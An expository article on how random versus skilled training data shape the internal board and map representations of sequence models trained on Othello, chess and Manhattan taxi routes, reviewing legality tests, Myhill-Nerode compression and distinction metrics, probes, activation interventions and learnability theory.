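# How the Diversity and Coverage of Training Data Shape the World Representations That Sequence Models Learn

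## Sequence models, their training data and the tests for a world state

A sequence model is a program that takes a list of symbols and outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next. Large language models do this with text. Researchers also train much smaller models on lists of board-game moves or driving directions, because they know exactly what produced those lists, either a board with fixed rules or a street map. The model receives only the list, not the board or the map. Some models trained this way still develop an internal record of the board that is good enough for a separate program to read off which disc lies where. Others predict nearly as well, but their internal record is far patchier.

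The training data seem to explain much of the difference. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) first made the comparison in Othello, where a network trained on randomly generated games predicted far fewer illegal moves than one trained on tournament games. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later compared training on random walks with training on shortest paths, using taxi routes through Manhattan, and random walks again gave better results. In these cases, an internal record has to capture the *world state*, the full situation (board position, place on a map) that determines what can legally happen next.

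### Training on moves alone

Nearly all the networks in these experiments are transformers, the architecture behind the GPT models. A transformer turns each symbol, or token, into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, the vector at one position can take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. These intermediate vectors are called the model's activations, and the model uses the last of them to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

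Training compares this forecast, step by step, with the token that actually came next in a recorded sequence, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log m(a_{t+1} \mid a_1 \dots a_t),$$

where $m(a_{t+1} \mid a_1 \dots a_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the recorded next token. Nothing else enters the objective. It contains no reward for winning and no label for the board. An illegal move carries no penalty of its own either: it costs the model only the probability that should have gone to the recorded move.

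In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour. Every trapped disc then changes colour. Whether a square is playable therefore depends on the colours of discs elsewhere on the board, which depend on all the moves so far. Li and colleagues trained their network without giving it the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square outside the central four, and each token started as a random vector, so the input did not show that B4 and C4 are neighbours.

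*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) uses a notation that gives a chess move as its starting square and destination, such as e2e4, with an extra letter when a pawn promotes. The notation doesn't name the piece, so a model can predict that g1f3 is legal only by somehow registering that a knight stands on g1. The world state in chess also includes more than the positions of the pieces. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) lists the other information that can change the legal result: castling rights, en passant (a pawn capture available for one turn only), the move clock behind one of the draw rules, and the history that counts towards a draw by repetition.

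A route in the Manhattan data consists of an origin, a destination, a string of compass directions and an end marker. The state includes both the current intersection and the destination, because the end marker is legal only there. With 4,580 intersections, there are about 21 million states.

### The kinds of data, and what "diverse" means

In random legal play, a program picks each move at random from the legal ones. Skilled play comes from strong humans or engines that are trying to win, and it uses only a small part of what the rules allow. Balogh and Jelasity train chess models on human games from the Lichess server, games by the engine Stockfish, and random games.

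Routes divide in much the same way. Unless there are ties, a driver following shortest paths always takes the same turn at a given junction for a given destination. Vafa and colleagues add a noisy version, perturbing the street lengths before computing the path to produce several near-shortest routes between the same two points. A random walk chooses each turn at random from those the map allows. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast on small grids.

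"Diversity" can refer to at least four properties that can vary separately, so calling the random data "more diverse" is imprecise.

**State coverage** is how much of the set of possible states, or of state-action pairs, appears in the data. The usual measure comes from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn good behaviour from a fixed log of past behaviour. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts the unique state-action pairs in a dataset and divides by the count in a reference dataset of the same size from the same environment. This measure is useful but coarse, because a thousand states with one action each score the same as a hundred states with ten actions each.

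**Action diversity** is how many different actions the data show from the same or similar states, which the blunt count does not measure. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that a policy with no randomness can visit many states because of chance events in the environment, yet leave a later learner unable to tell what the policy's actions did. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that fully random behaviour covers the actions very well, but only in the states it can reach. Random chess play presumably seldom reaches the positions that strong players aim for, so it may have more action diversity than expert play in every position it reaches and still miss whole regions of the game.

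The **number of histories that reach one state** matters because a world state, unlike a memory of the move list, is the same whichever moves led to it. In chess, reaching the same position by different move orders is called a transposition. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, gives the example of d4, d5, c4 and c4, d5, d4. How common transpositions are depends on what counts as the same state. *A Minimax Algorithm Better Than Alpha-beta?* (2017) finds that they shrink the smallest tree a chess program must search by a factor of 4 at a depth of nine moves. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also required castling rights, clocks and repetition history to match, which eliminated most of the apparent transpositions. In a test with an untrained network, sharing results between paths saved under 0.2% of the position evaluations. The two figures measure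 different things, and the second comes from aimless play, but a sequence model's training data may contain fewer examples of different histories reaching the same state than the board positions alone would suggest.

**Quantity** is the number of games or routes, and it is the property that most often confounds comparisons. Li and colleagues had about 112,000 tournament games for training and 20 million random ones. A difference between the two resulting models could come from the kind of play or from the random set being nearly 180 times as large. Some studies hold quantity fixed. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) uses 100,000 interactions for each of three ways of collecting robot data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compares two sets of 1,000 robot episodes, one from an earlier training checkpoint with broader behaviour and one from the final checkpoint. The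 broader set yields lower prediction error on held-out episodes. This is decent evidence that breadth matters apart from quantity, though it comes from simulators of robot scenes, which are quite different from move lists.

A town with a single square block shows how the four properties can vary separately. Suppose that every trip starts at the north-west corner. A dataset of a thousand copies of the route "east, south" visits three of the four corners, shows at most one move from each, and reaches each by only one history. If half of the copies are replaced with the route "south", the dataset still has a thousand routes, but it now covers every corner and shows two moves from the start. Each corner still has only one history. Adding the route "south, east" gives the south-east corner a second history, so the data contain, for the first time, two different histories that a model should treat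 alike.

### Legality rate, and a predictor without a board

The oldest and simplest test checks whether the model's most probable next token is legal at each step of games or routes that it did not train on. The legality rate is the share of these predictions that are legal. An untrained copy of the Othello network fails this test 93% of the time, so a low error rate shows that the network learned something.

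Vafa and colleagues show how little that something can be with an example they call cumulative Connect-4. The grid has seven columns and $n$ rows. Players take turns dropping discs into columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone has four in a row. A move is legal as long as its column has room. The colours don't affect which moves are legal, so the state is just the seven column heights.

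Now take a predictor that gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7, always, whatever the history. It carries no information about the board. With $n = 1000$, each column can have any height from 0 to 1,000, which makes $1001^7$ states, and in a fraction

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

of them no column is full. Every move is legal there, so the predictor is legal in over 99% of states. The fault lies in the test: in most states, one step ahead, there is nothing to get wrong. Real domains are less extreme, but the discount applies to them too. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, note that on a street map even a blind guess has some chance of being a legal turn.

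Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole set of legal sequences if its next-token predictions are *exactly* right, meaning that after every legal history it allows all the legal tokens and no others. But the Connect-4 predictor shows that a model can be nearly right about next tokens without having recovered anything.

A legality rate is also an average over test games that usually resemble the training games. The corresponding worst-case property is soundness. Write $W(s)$ for the set of legal continuations of a history $s$, and $m(s)$ for the model's chosen next move. The model is sound if $m(s) \in W(s)$ for every legal history $s$ that has a continuation, so a single illegal move makes it unsound. Balogh and Jelasity aim for soundness because classical results in learning theory show that a model that is both sound and complete (able to produce every legal sequence)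 cannot be learned from samples, while soundness alone is possible in principle. Their chess models with the largest training sets reached legality rates between 99.75% and 99.98%, but none was sound, because an opponent could force illegal replies by playing only legal moves chosen to provoke errors.

### Compression and distinction

If looking one step ahead is not enough, we can consider every possible continuation. Call two histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ equivalent if, for every continuation $x$, the sequence $s_1x$ is legal exactly when $s_2x$ is legal. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each state and token. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result in formal language theory from the late 1950s, states that a finite automaton can generate a set of legal sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence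 classes, and that the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class.

A state is defined here entirely by the sequences that can legally follow it. Two histories reach the same state if they have exactly the same legal continuations. Otherwise, at least one continuation, possibly a long one, is legal after only one of them.

In Connect-4, for example, suppose board A has two free places in column 1, board B has one, and the boards are otherwise identical, with plenty of room in the other columns. Every next move is legal on both boards, so no one-step test can separate them. The sequence 1, 1 is legal on A but not on B, so it separates them, as does 1, 4, 4, 1. Vafa and colleagues call the set of sequences legal from both states the *Myhill-Nerode interior*, and the set of shortest sequences legal from the first state but not from the second the *boundary*. The interior can be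 very large. For one pair of boards that they draw, the shortest separating sequence has four moves, but about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate the boards.

Their two tests compare the true boundary with the one that the model's behaviour implies. Take two histories. Let $D$ be the set of sequences that are legal after the first history but not after the second, and $B$ the true boundary between the states that the histories reach. Let $\hat{D}$ be the set of sequences that the model accepts after the first history but not after the second, and $\hat{B}$ the boundary that the model's behaviour implies. Then

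$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat{D}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{B} \cap D|}{|\hat{B}|}.$$

Recall is the share of truly separating sequences that the model also treats as separating. Precision is the share of sequences the model treats as separating that do separate the states.

*Sequence distinction* measures precision and recall for two histories that reach different states. *Sequence compression* uses two different histories that reach the same state, so the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. Any sequence that the model accepts after only one of the histories is an error. Precision is 1 if there are no such sequences and 0 otherwise.

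Both tests are needed because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. The uniform Connect-4 predictor accepts every move after every history, so it never treats two histories differently. Its compression score is therefore perfect, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every history as a separate situation would instead do badly on compression. The Manhattan model trained on random walks shows a similar pattern, scoring 0.99 and 1.00 on distinction but 0.50 on compression.

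Vafa and colleagues sample continuations because there are too many to enumerate. For the compression test, they draw 30 continuations from the model after the first history and check whether the model also accepts each one after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them. More samples could only add failures, so the published scores are upper bounds.

The test's weak point is its definition of "accepts". A transformer gives every token some probability above zero, so it would accept every sequence if any nonzero probability counted. Vafa and colleagues set a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 0.01, and count a sequence as accepted if every token in it has a probability above $\epsilon$. Balogh and Jelasity object that the threshold is ad hoc. If a legal move has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other, the pair fails, even though the model barely distinguishes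 the two histories. The problem is worse for models of skilled play, because next-token training on expert games gives a model no way to distinguish an illegal move from a terrible one. Both are absent from the data, so both should get a probability near zero. Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds and acceptance rules, which answers the objection that their results depend on choosing 0.01 but does not solve the problem with terrible moves.

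A subtler problem is the source of the test histories. The compression test uses random walks on maps, and for Othello it uses boards that at least two of 1,000 random games reached. These histories look more like one kind of training data than the other, which biases the test. On maps, a filter reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, by dropping any history with a step to which the model assigns a probability below $\epsilon$. In Othello, the boards that two random games share must also be mostly early ones, so the score mainly measures performance on openings.

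### Probes

The tests so far use only the model's outputs, whereas a probe is a small classifier that predicts the world state from the model's activations at some layer. Training the probe does not change the sequence model. For Othello, Li and colleagues trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$ from an activation vector $x$, where $Wx$ contains a weighted sum for each label. A nonlinear probe adds a layer of hidden units between the activations and the output.

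Their linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. The nonlinear probes got down to 1.7% on the model trained on random games, against about 26% on the untrained network, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained a linear probe on the same network to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it reached 99.6% accuracy. The players alternate, so "black" means "mine" at odd steps and "yours" at even ones, and no single weighted sum of the mine-or-yours directions can give a disc's color at every step. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained to predict the wrong variables, even when the model represents the board linearly.

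Probes can also mislead in the other direction, because a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task itself from limited information in the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed also training the same probe on a control task that assigns a random label to each type of input, so that only the probe could have learned it. They call the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. In their experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows why the control is needed. A nonlinear probe for the colour of objects put the right answer in its top ten 82–88% of the time on six language models, but it scored 88–99% on the control task, so the first result is not good evidence that the models represent colour. The untrained network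 in the Othello experiments serves a related purpose by showing how much a probe can extract before the network has learned anything.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes three claims that people often merge: that information is present, that a linear probe can read it, and that only a more complex decoder can read it. None of these claims implies that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

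### Interventions

To find out whether a representation matters to the predictions, one has to change it and watch. Li and colleagues took a position, chose one square, and altered the activations until their probe reported the opposite colour there. The method is gradient descent with the roles reversed: the probe's weights stay fixed and the activation vector moves,

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

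where $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $B'$ is the altered board, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error between them and $\alpha$ is a step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer, since those layers otherwise pull in information about the original board. Then they compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on $B'$.

Without any edit, the network's predictions differ from the legal moves of the altered board by about 2.7 moves on average. Nanda and colleagues report average errors of 0.12 for the gradient method and 0.10 for their own, which only adds the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The edits work even for boards that no legal game could reach. These results are strong evidence that this network's predictions depend on its board representation, which a probe alone could not have shown.

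The network's predictions may not always depend on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues also compared the layer at which the correct board first becomes readable with the layer at which the correct moves do. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the board. Few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are playable, so the network may be able to predict legal moves with a shortcut. Editing the represented board still changes the predictions in these endgames, with an average error of 0.112, so the network seems to have more than one way to reach the same answer.

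Successful edits can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common methods push activations outside the range the network normally produces. Some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as fifteen. The network's response to such activations may reveal little about how it normally operates. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes two other problems. An edit can succeed by activating a parallel pathway that is normally inactive, although researchers dispute how often this happens. A method that allows a flexible enough mapping between activations and states can also match any network to any algorithm.

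Decoding a model's internal representations can also contradict the conclusion drawn from a behavioural test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test on the Manhattan model trained on random walks, including 94 pairs that had failed. In every pair, both histories decoded to the correct shared intersection. When they kept the histories fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The failures came from long, unusual continuations on which the model's tracking of its position later broke down, so a low compression score may reflect the difficulty of the remaining route more than conflicting representations of the current position.

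One response is to measure compression on the activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) takes two inputs that lead to the same state and divides the number of neurons active on both by the number active on either. This avoids the probability threshold and the long continuations, but it has the same problem as probes, because two histories can activate the same neurons even if those neurons have little effect on the predicted next move.

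## Why predicting random legal play and predicting skilled play demand different knowledge

A sequence model can reach the lowest possible training loss without holding the rules of a game or a map of the streets. It only has to match the probabilities with which moves follow histories in its data. Write $p(a \mid s)$ for the probability that move $a$ follows history $s$ in the data. The model's average loss after $s$ is then

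$$-\sum_a p(a \mid s)\,\ln m(a \mid s) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the data are, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$ is the extra loss from wrong forecasts, and it is zero only when $m$ equals $p$. So tracking a fact about the board can reduce a model's loss only if the probabilities of present or future moves depend on that fact. Two players facing the same board under the same rules can have quite different move distributions $p$.

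### The price of an error under random legal play

When a program picks uniformly among $k$ legal moves, $p$ is $1/k$ for each of them and zero for every other move. The list of legal moves therefore fully determines the best possible forecast.

Suppose that ten moves are legal and a model spreads its probability evenly over twelve, the ten legal ones and two illegal ones. Its loss is $\ln 12$, which is $\ln(12/10)$, or about 0.18 nats, above the minimum of $\ln 10$ (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). Overlooking a legal move raises the loss more. If a model gives one of the ten a probability of 0.001 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, its loss is about 0.37 nats above the minimum.

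Confusing two boards also increases a model's loss. Suppose two equally common boards have ten legal moves each and share eight of them. A model that treats the boards as the same does best by predicting the average of the two distributions, which gives each unshared move half the probability it should have. This raises the model's expected loss on either board by $0.2 \ln 2$, or about 0.14 nats.

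In the LessWrong post *Large language models learn to represent the world*, gjm (2023) suggests that in most Othello positions, the legal moves may be enough to reconstruct most of the discs. If so, a network that predicts random games well almost has to represent the board in some form. A successful probe would also be a bit less impressive, since it might be reconstructing the board from the legal moves.

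### Bad moves and illegal moves under skilled play

Suppose experts play from the position with ten legal moves and choose equally often between two of them. The lowest possible loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. A predictor that knows every legal move but no strategy has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.30 nats. Learning which two moves the experts choose therefore lowers the loss by 1.61 nats, and a model that has learned this gains nothing more from learning which of the remaining moves are legal. Putting 1% of its probability on a terrible legal move raises its loss by about 0.01 nats, the same as putting it on an illegal move.

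Skilled games leave out bad moves as well as illegal ones, so a model trained on them may not learn to tell the two apart. Balogh and Jelasity try to remove this problem by training some of their chess models on all the legal moves at once. On LessWrong, a commenter called Vaniver suggested that the problem explains the weaker Othello network, because high-level play might be compatible with several rule sets, whereas random games clearly separate legal moves from illegal ones. In reply, gjm granted that no amount of expert play can rule out a version of Othello that forbids one particular stupid move in one particular position.

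Pawn promotion in chess is a less contrived example. A pawn that reaches the last rank must become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and strong players nearly always choose the queen. Another commenter in the same discussion predicted that an observer would need far more than 1,000 grandmaster games to be sure of the complete rule, including that promotion is compulsory and that a pawn can't become a king. In random legal play, a pawn promoting on a given square is equally likely to become any of the four pieces.

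The difference is partly one of degree, because experts sometimes play strange moves. If ten moves are legal and a program picks among them at random, the chance that a particular move never appears in 100 visits to the position is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, so its absence would be strong evidence that it is illegal. If experts choose the move once in 10,000 visits, it will be missing from 100 visits 99% of the time, and its absence would be equally strong evidence only after about 105,000 visits. Few positions beyond the opening recur anywhere near that often, so a model has to pool evidence from similar positions in either case, but random play gives it much more evidence to pool.

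How serious this is depends on what the learner assumes. gjm argued that a person would infer the correct rules of Othello from fairly few expert games, because those rules are simpler than "Othello minus one stupid move". The reply was that people learn to prefer simple rules from other games, and a transformer trained only on Othello move lists has no other games to learn from. Since the expert games are consistent with both sets of rules, which set the network learns depends on its own inclinations. Even a network inclined towards simple rules would have to give bad legal moves almost no probability to predict experts well, so its predictions would not show which rules it had inferred.

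### What a learner can work out from valid examples

In 1967, Mark Gold proposed a model of learning from valid examples alone. An adversary secretly picks one language, meaning any set of strings, from a list of candidates. It then shows the learner only strings from that language, one at a time and in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate but isn't told whether it is correct. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right language.

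Gold proved that no learner can succeed in general, even when the candidates are the languages that finite automata produce. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a proof with integers in place of strings. The candidates include "all integers", "all integers from 0 up", "all integers from −1 up" and so on. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that might be the true answer. Then the adversary shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 up", then shows −2, and so on forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the true answer is "all integers", but the learner is wrong infinitely many times.

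The difficulty arises when one candidate set contains another. A learner that guesses too small a set will eventually see a string that refutes its guess, but if it guesses too large a set, every string it sees will be consistent with the guess, so no string will reveal the error.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan then require the learner only to produce new strings that belong to the language, not to name it. This is possible for every countable list of infinite languages. In the easy case of arithmetic progressions, a learner that has seen 3 and 7 can safely output 11, 15, 19 and so on without determining whether the true step is 1, 2 or 4, because every progression that contains 3 and 7 and continues upwards also contains those numbers.

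For harder collections, their procedure goes through the candidates in order and drops any that the examples contradict. Of those that remain, it keeps only the candidates that lie inside every remaining candidate before them in the list. These form a chain in which each set lies inside the one before. The true language eventually joins the chain and stays there, so every later set in the chain lies inside it. The learner looks at a growing part of the list and generates from the last set in the chain. From some point on, all of its output is valid, although it can never tell when that point has come.

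The learner may end up generating only a small part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition allows a successful generator to leave out valid strings. Generation therefore resembles soundness, while identification would also require completeness. For example, a player whose only mistake about the rules of Othello was to think that one bad move was illegal would still never make an illegal move.

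These theorems fit board games only loosely. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume infinite languages, because a generator would run out of new strings in a finite one. Othello has only finitely many games, and Balogh and Jelasity cut their chess data off at 150 moves. In principle, a learner can identify any finite language by always guessing "exactly the strings so far", but there are too many possible chess games for this to be practical. Gold's adversary can also withhold a string for arbitrarily long, so a string's absence is not evidence that it is outside the language. Random play does not withhold moves in this way, and the calculation above shows how quickly a missing move becomes informative.

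The most important assumption here is that every valid string eventually appears. Random legal play satisfies it because every legal game has a positive probability, but a source of skilled games may not. If some legal games never occur in that source, the language the learner sees is the set of games that skilled players produce. A guarantee of valid output then covers only those games, but soundness in chess also covers histories that no sensible player would create. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts, where the adversary picks an opening that the generator must complete, but the examples still have to come from the whole language.

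### A five-by-five grid

The same contrast appears on a map small enough to work through by hand. The map is a grid of five columns and five rows, on which a driver may move one cell north, south, east or west but may not leave it.

Suppose the first dataset consists of goal-directed routes. Each one lists a starting cell, a destination to the north-east, the moves and an end marker. The driver always goes east until the column is right, then north until the row is right. To predict these routes perfectly, a model has to subtract the start from the destination and count down the remaining columns and rows. It predicts east while columns remain, then north while rows remain, then the end marker.

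The rule uses only the remaining displacement. If the driver has two columns and one row to go, the rule gives the same forecast in all twelve cells where the driver could be. It doesn't depend on the edge of the grid, because the destination lies inside the grid and the driver never overshoots, so it would work unchanged on an infinite plane. The rule is a shortcut in the sense used here. A model that had learned it could achieve a perfect legality rate on new routes of the same kind, but would have no basis for identifying the legal turns in the top right corner.

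The second dataset consists of random walks that begin from a stated cell. The next turn is equally likely to be any legal one, so the forecast depends only on which edges the driver is touching. The cells therefore fall into nine classes. Each of the four corners is its own class because each has a different pair of legal turns. The three cells between the corners on each side form another four classes, one per side. The nine interior cells, where all four turns are legal, form the last class.

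The 25 cells fall into only nine classes, so predicting one step ahead doesn't require knowing the exact position, but predicting two steps does. From the second column, a driver can go west once but not twice. From the fourth, a driver can go east once but not twice, and from the middle column, a driver can go twice in either direction. Rows work the same way. Continuations of length two therefore separate all 25 cells, and to predict later turns correctly, a model has to distinguish the cells from the start.

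A predictor that ignores position and always gives each direction a probability of 1/4 has an excess loss of zero in the interior, $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$ nats on a side and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats in a corner. A long random walk visits each cell in proportion to its number of legal turns, so 45% of its turns are in the interior, 45% on the sides and 10% in the corners. The average excess loss is therefore about 0.20 nats per turn.

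On a grid of 101 by 101 cells, the same predictor loses less than 0.009 nats per turn, because the walk rarely touches an edge. Separating every cell also takes continuations of up to 50 turns. Knowing the position still helps to predict random data there, but the benefit is more than twenty times smaller. Random play is informative only where moves are often illegal, and the cumulative Connect-4 game of Vafa and colleagues is an extreme case of a world where they rarely are.

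### The histories that a perfect predictor must keep apart

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the physics of complex systems, describes the general case of what happened on the grid. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define the *causal states* of a process by grouping together all histories that give the same probabilities to every possible future. They describe building these groups in steps. The first step groups histories by their forecasts for the next symbol, the second splits those groups by the forecasts for the next two symbols, and so on until no group splits. For the random walk, this process starts with nine groups and ends with 25.

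They prove that no other way of summarising a history predicts the future better than its causal state. Any summary that predicts equally well must group histories in the same way or more finely, and a finer grouping needs at least as much memory. The causal states are therefore a minimal sufficient statistic, which means they keep everything about the past that bears on the future and nothing else.

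*Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* traces the idea of causal states to Nerode's grouping of histories, which also underlies the compression and distinction tests. Nerode's grouping depends only on which continuations are legal, while causal states also depend on their probabilities. For uniform random play, the two groupings coincide. The probability of a continuation is the product of $1/k$ over its steps, where $k$ is the number of legal moves at each step. Two histories with the same legal continuations have the same $k$ at every step, so they give every continuation the same probability. Conversely, two histories that give every continuation the same probability have the same legal continuations, because the legal continuations are exactly those with probability above zero.

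Perfect prediction of random legal play requires exactly the distinctions that define the world state, which is the best theoretical reason to expect a model trained on random data to learn that state. When moves are chosen any other way, the distinctions needed for prediction can differ from those that define the world state. For example, the causal state of an "east, then north" route, meaning the information needed to predict the remaining moves, is the remaining displacement, which does not include the driver's location.

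The theorems also do not apply to histories with probability zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that an equally good and equally simple predictor could disagree with the causal states on histories that never occur. Under random legal play, every legal history has a nonzero probability, although a finite dataset will miss most of the long ones. Under skilled play, the excluded histories could cover most of the game's legal positions.

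Another gap is that the theory concerns predicting all futures, while training rewards predicting the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain why a model might keep distinctions that make no difference to the next token. A difference between two histories may affect a much later token, which a model would predict badly if it had discarded that difference. For example, one of their test processes, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a model that has forgotten it can predict the third no better than chance.

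Their experiments use processes with hidden states, so an ideal predictor holds a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every token. An ideal predictor would do the same on the grid if the starting cell were unknown. Each turn would narrow down the position, and four wests in a row would place the driver in the first column. Shai and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on sequences from such processes, calculated the correct belief state for every input, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs.

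In Mess3, a process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the linear map recovered that fractal from the final layer. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling which belief belonged to which input made the recovered pattern collapse to a point, so the fitting procedure alone had not produced the fractal.

Random-Random-XOR has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. No single layer contained the full set, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$). Next-token training had evidently preserved information that is useful only for predicting later tokens.

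This is good evidence for the theory under conditions very close to ideal. The processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the networks read ten tokens at a time. With three tokens there are only 59,049 inputs of that length, and training drew fresh sequences for a million epochs, so it probably covered nearly every possible input. The experiments therefore don't test partial coverage. They also used linear readouts without interventions, so they don't show that the networks use the beliefs to make their predictions.

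The argument is weaker for transformers than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries forward only a summary of the past, so it has to keep every relevant distinction in that summary to predict as well as possible. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens and recompute what it needs. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and offer it as a hypothesis that their results support.

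They also suggest that in Othello and chess the belief states are the board states, because each board determines the distribution of future moves. But the distribution doesn't always determine the board. In cumulative Connect-4 under random play, for example, different boards with the same column heights have the same distribution of future moves. Shai and colleagues themselves also point out that a realistic board game has far more states than a network has dimensions. A network could therefore represent beliefs about those states only in compressed form, and the theory doesn't predict which parts would be preserved.

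### Skilled play can demand more of the board

Skilled and goal-directed data are not always the poorer source, though they have looked that way so far. A strong player's choice may depend on every piece on the board, and on features that have no effect on which moves are legal.

Suppose cumulative Connect-4 is changed so that players score a point for each line of four and try to win. Predicting random play still requires only the column heights, but predicting skilled play also requires the disc colours. With ten discs of each colour on the board, a single set of heights can have up to 184,756 colour patterns. All of these patterns allow the same legal continuations, but many call for different moves. Training on skilled games would therefore reward a far more detailed representation of the board in this game.

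The same is true of maps once they have some structure. If a wall separates the third and fourth cells of the bottom row in the five-by-five grid, a driver on a shortest path with two columns east and one row north to go must turn north from the third cell, but can go east from the cell directly above it. The displacement is the same in both cells, so it is no longer enough to predict the next move, and the model also needs the position. The more irregular the map, the more of it a model must learn to predict shortest paths, at least along the streets those paths use.

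In Othello and chess, predicting skilled play adds less to the state a model must track. Nearly every disc or piece affects the legality of some later move, so a model already needs most of the board to predict random legal play. Predicting skilled play mainly requires further computation on that board, such as working out threats and the safety of the king, plus facts about the players. For example, a model of human games of mixed skill predicts better if it can infer how strong the players are.

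Predicting skilled play can require almost no knowledge of the position. Two chess engines with no randomness will play the same game every time they start from the same position, so a model can predict that game perfectly by memorizing the move at each turn. Most archives of expert games are far more varied, but a model can still continue a popular opening from memory without working out where the pieces are. The knowledge needed to predict skilled play thus depends on how much the play varies and how closely the players' choices follow the details of the position.

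### Identifiability, training signal and coverage

The case for random data runs together several claims that call for different evidence.

The bad-versus-illegal problem and Gold's theorem are about *identifiability*, i.e. whether unlimited data of a given kind would be enough to determine the rules. If expert games never contain a certain legal move, more of them won't show that it is legal. But identifiability alone cannot explain why the Othello network trained on championship games ranks an illegal move first about 5% of the time. As gjm pointed out in the discussion, a network that treated only good moves as legal would still rank a good, legal move first. The legality rate depends only on the top-ranked move, so it isn't affected by confusion about which unplayed moves are legal, which changes the bottom of the ranking.

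The calculations in nats estimate the strength of the training signal, which is how much the loss falls per example when a model gets the state right. A weak signal is a practical obstacle that more games, longer training or a larger network should reduce. gjm first guessed that the cause was a network too small to capture both legality and good strategy. He later decided that the number of games was the more likely cause, since the random set was much larger. If either explanation is right, the kind of play might not matter much.

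*Coverage* describes which positions the training data gives the model any signal about. The exemption for histories of probability zero would allow a network to track the board perfectly in the positions that experts reach and fail elsewhere. Such a network should do well on new expert games and badly on out-of-distribution ones. The 5% error rate comes from championship games, so a lack of coverage doesn't easily explain it either, unless the championship set is so small that even new games of the same kind soon reach positions unlike those in training. In that case, the effects of coverage and quantity are hard to tell apart.

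A network that has learned the rules perfectly can also predict illegal moves if it reconstructs the board incorrectly. A commenter in the same thread observed that a transformer has to rebuild the board from the move list at every turn, like someone playing blindfold. If it misplaces a disc, it may apply the right rule to the wrong board. The commenter proposed supplying the full board along with each move. If the illegal predictions then disappear, the network had learned the rules but was reconstructing the board incorrectly. This test would help diagnose a network, but it would also remove the need for an internal record of the board, which the Othello experiment set out to find.

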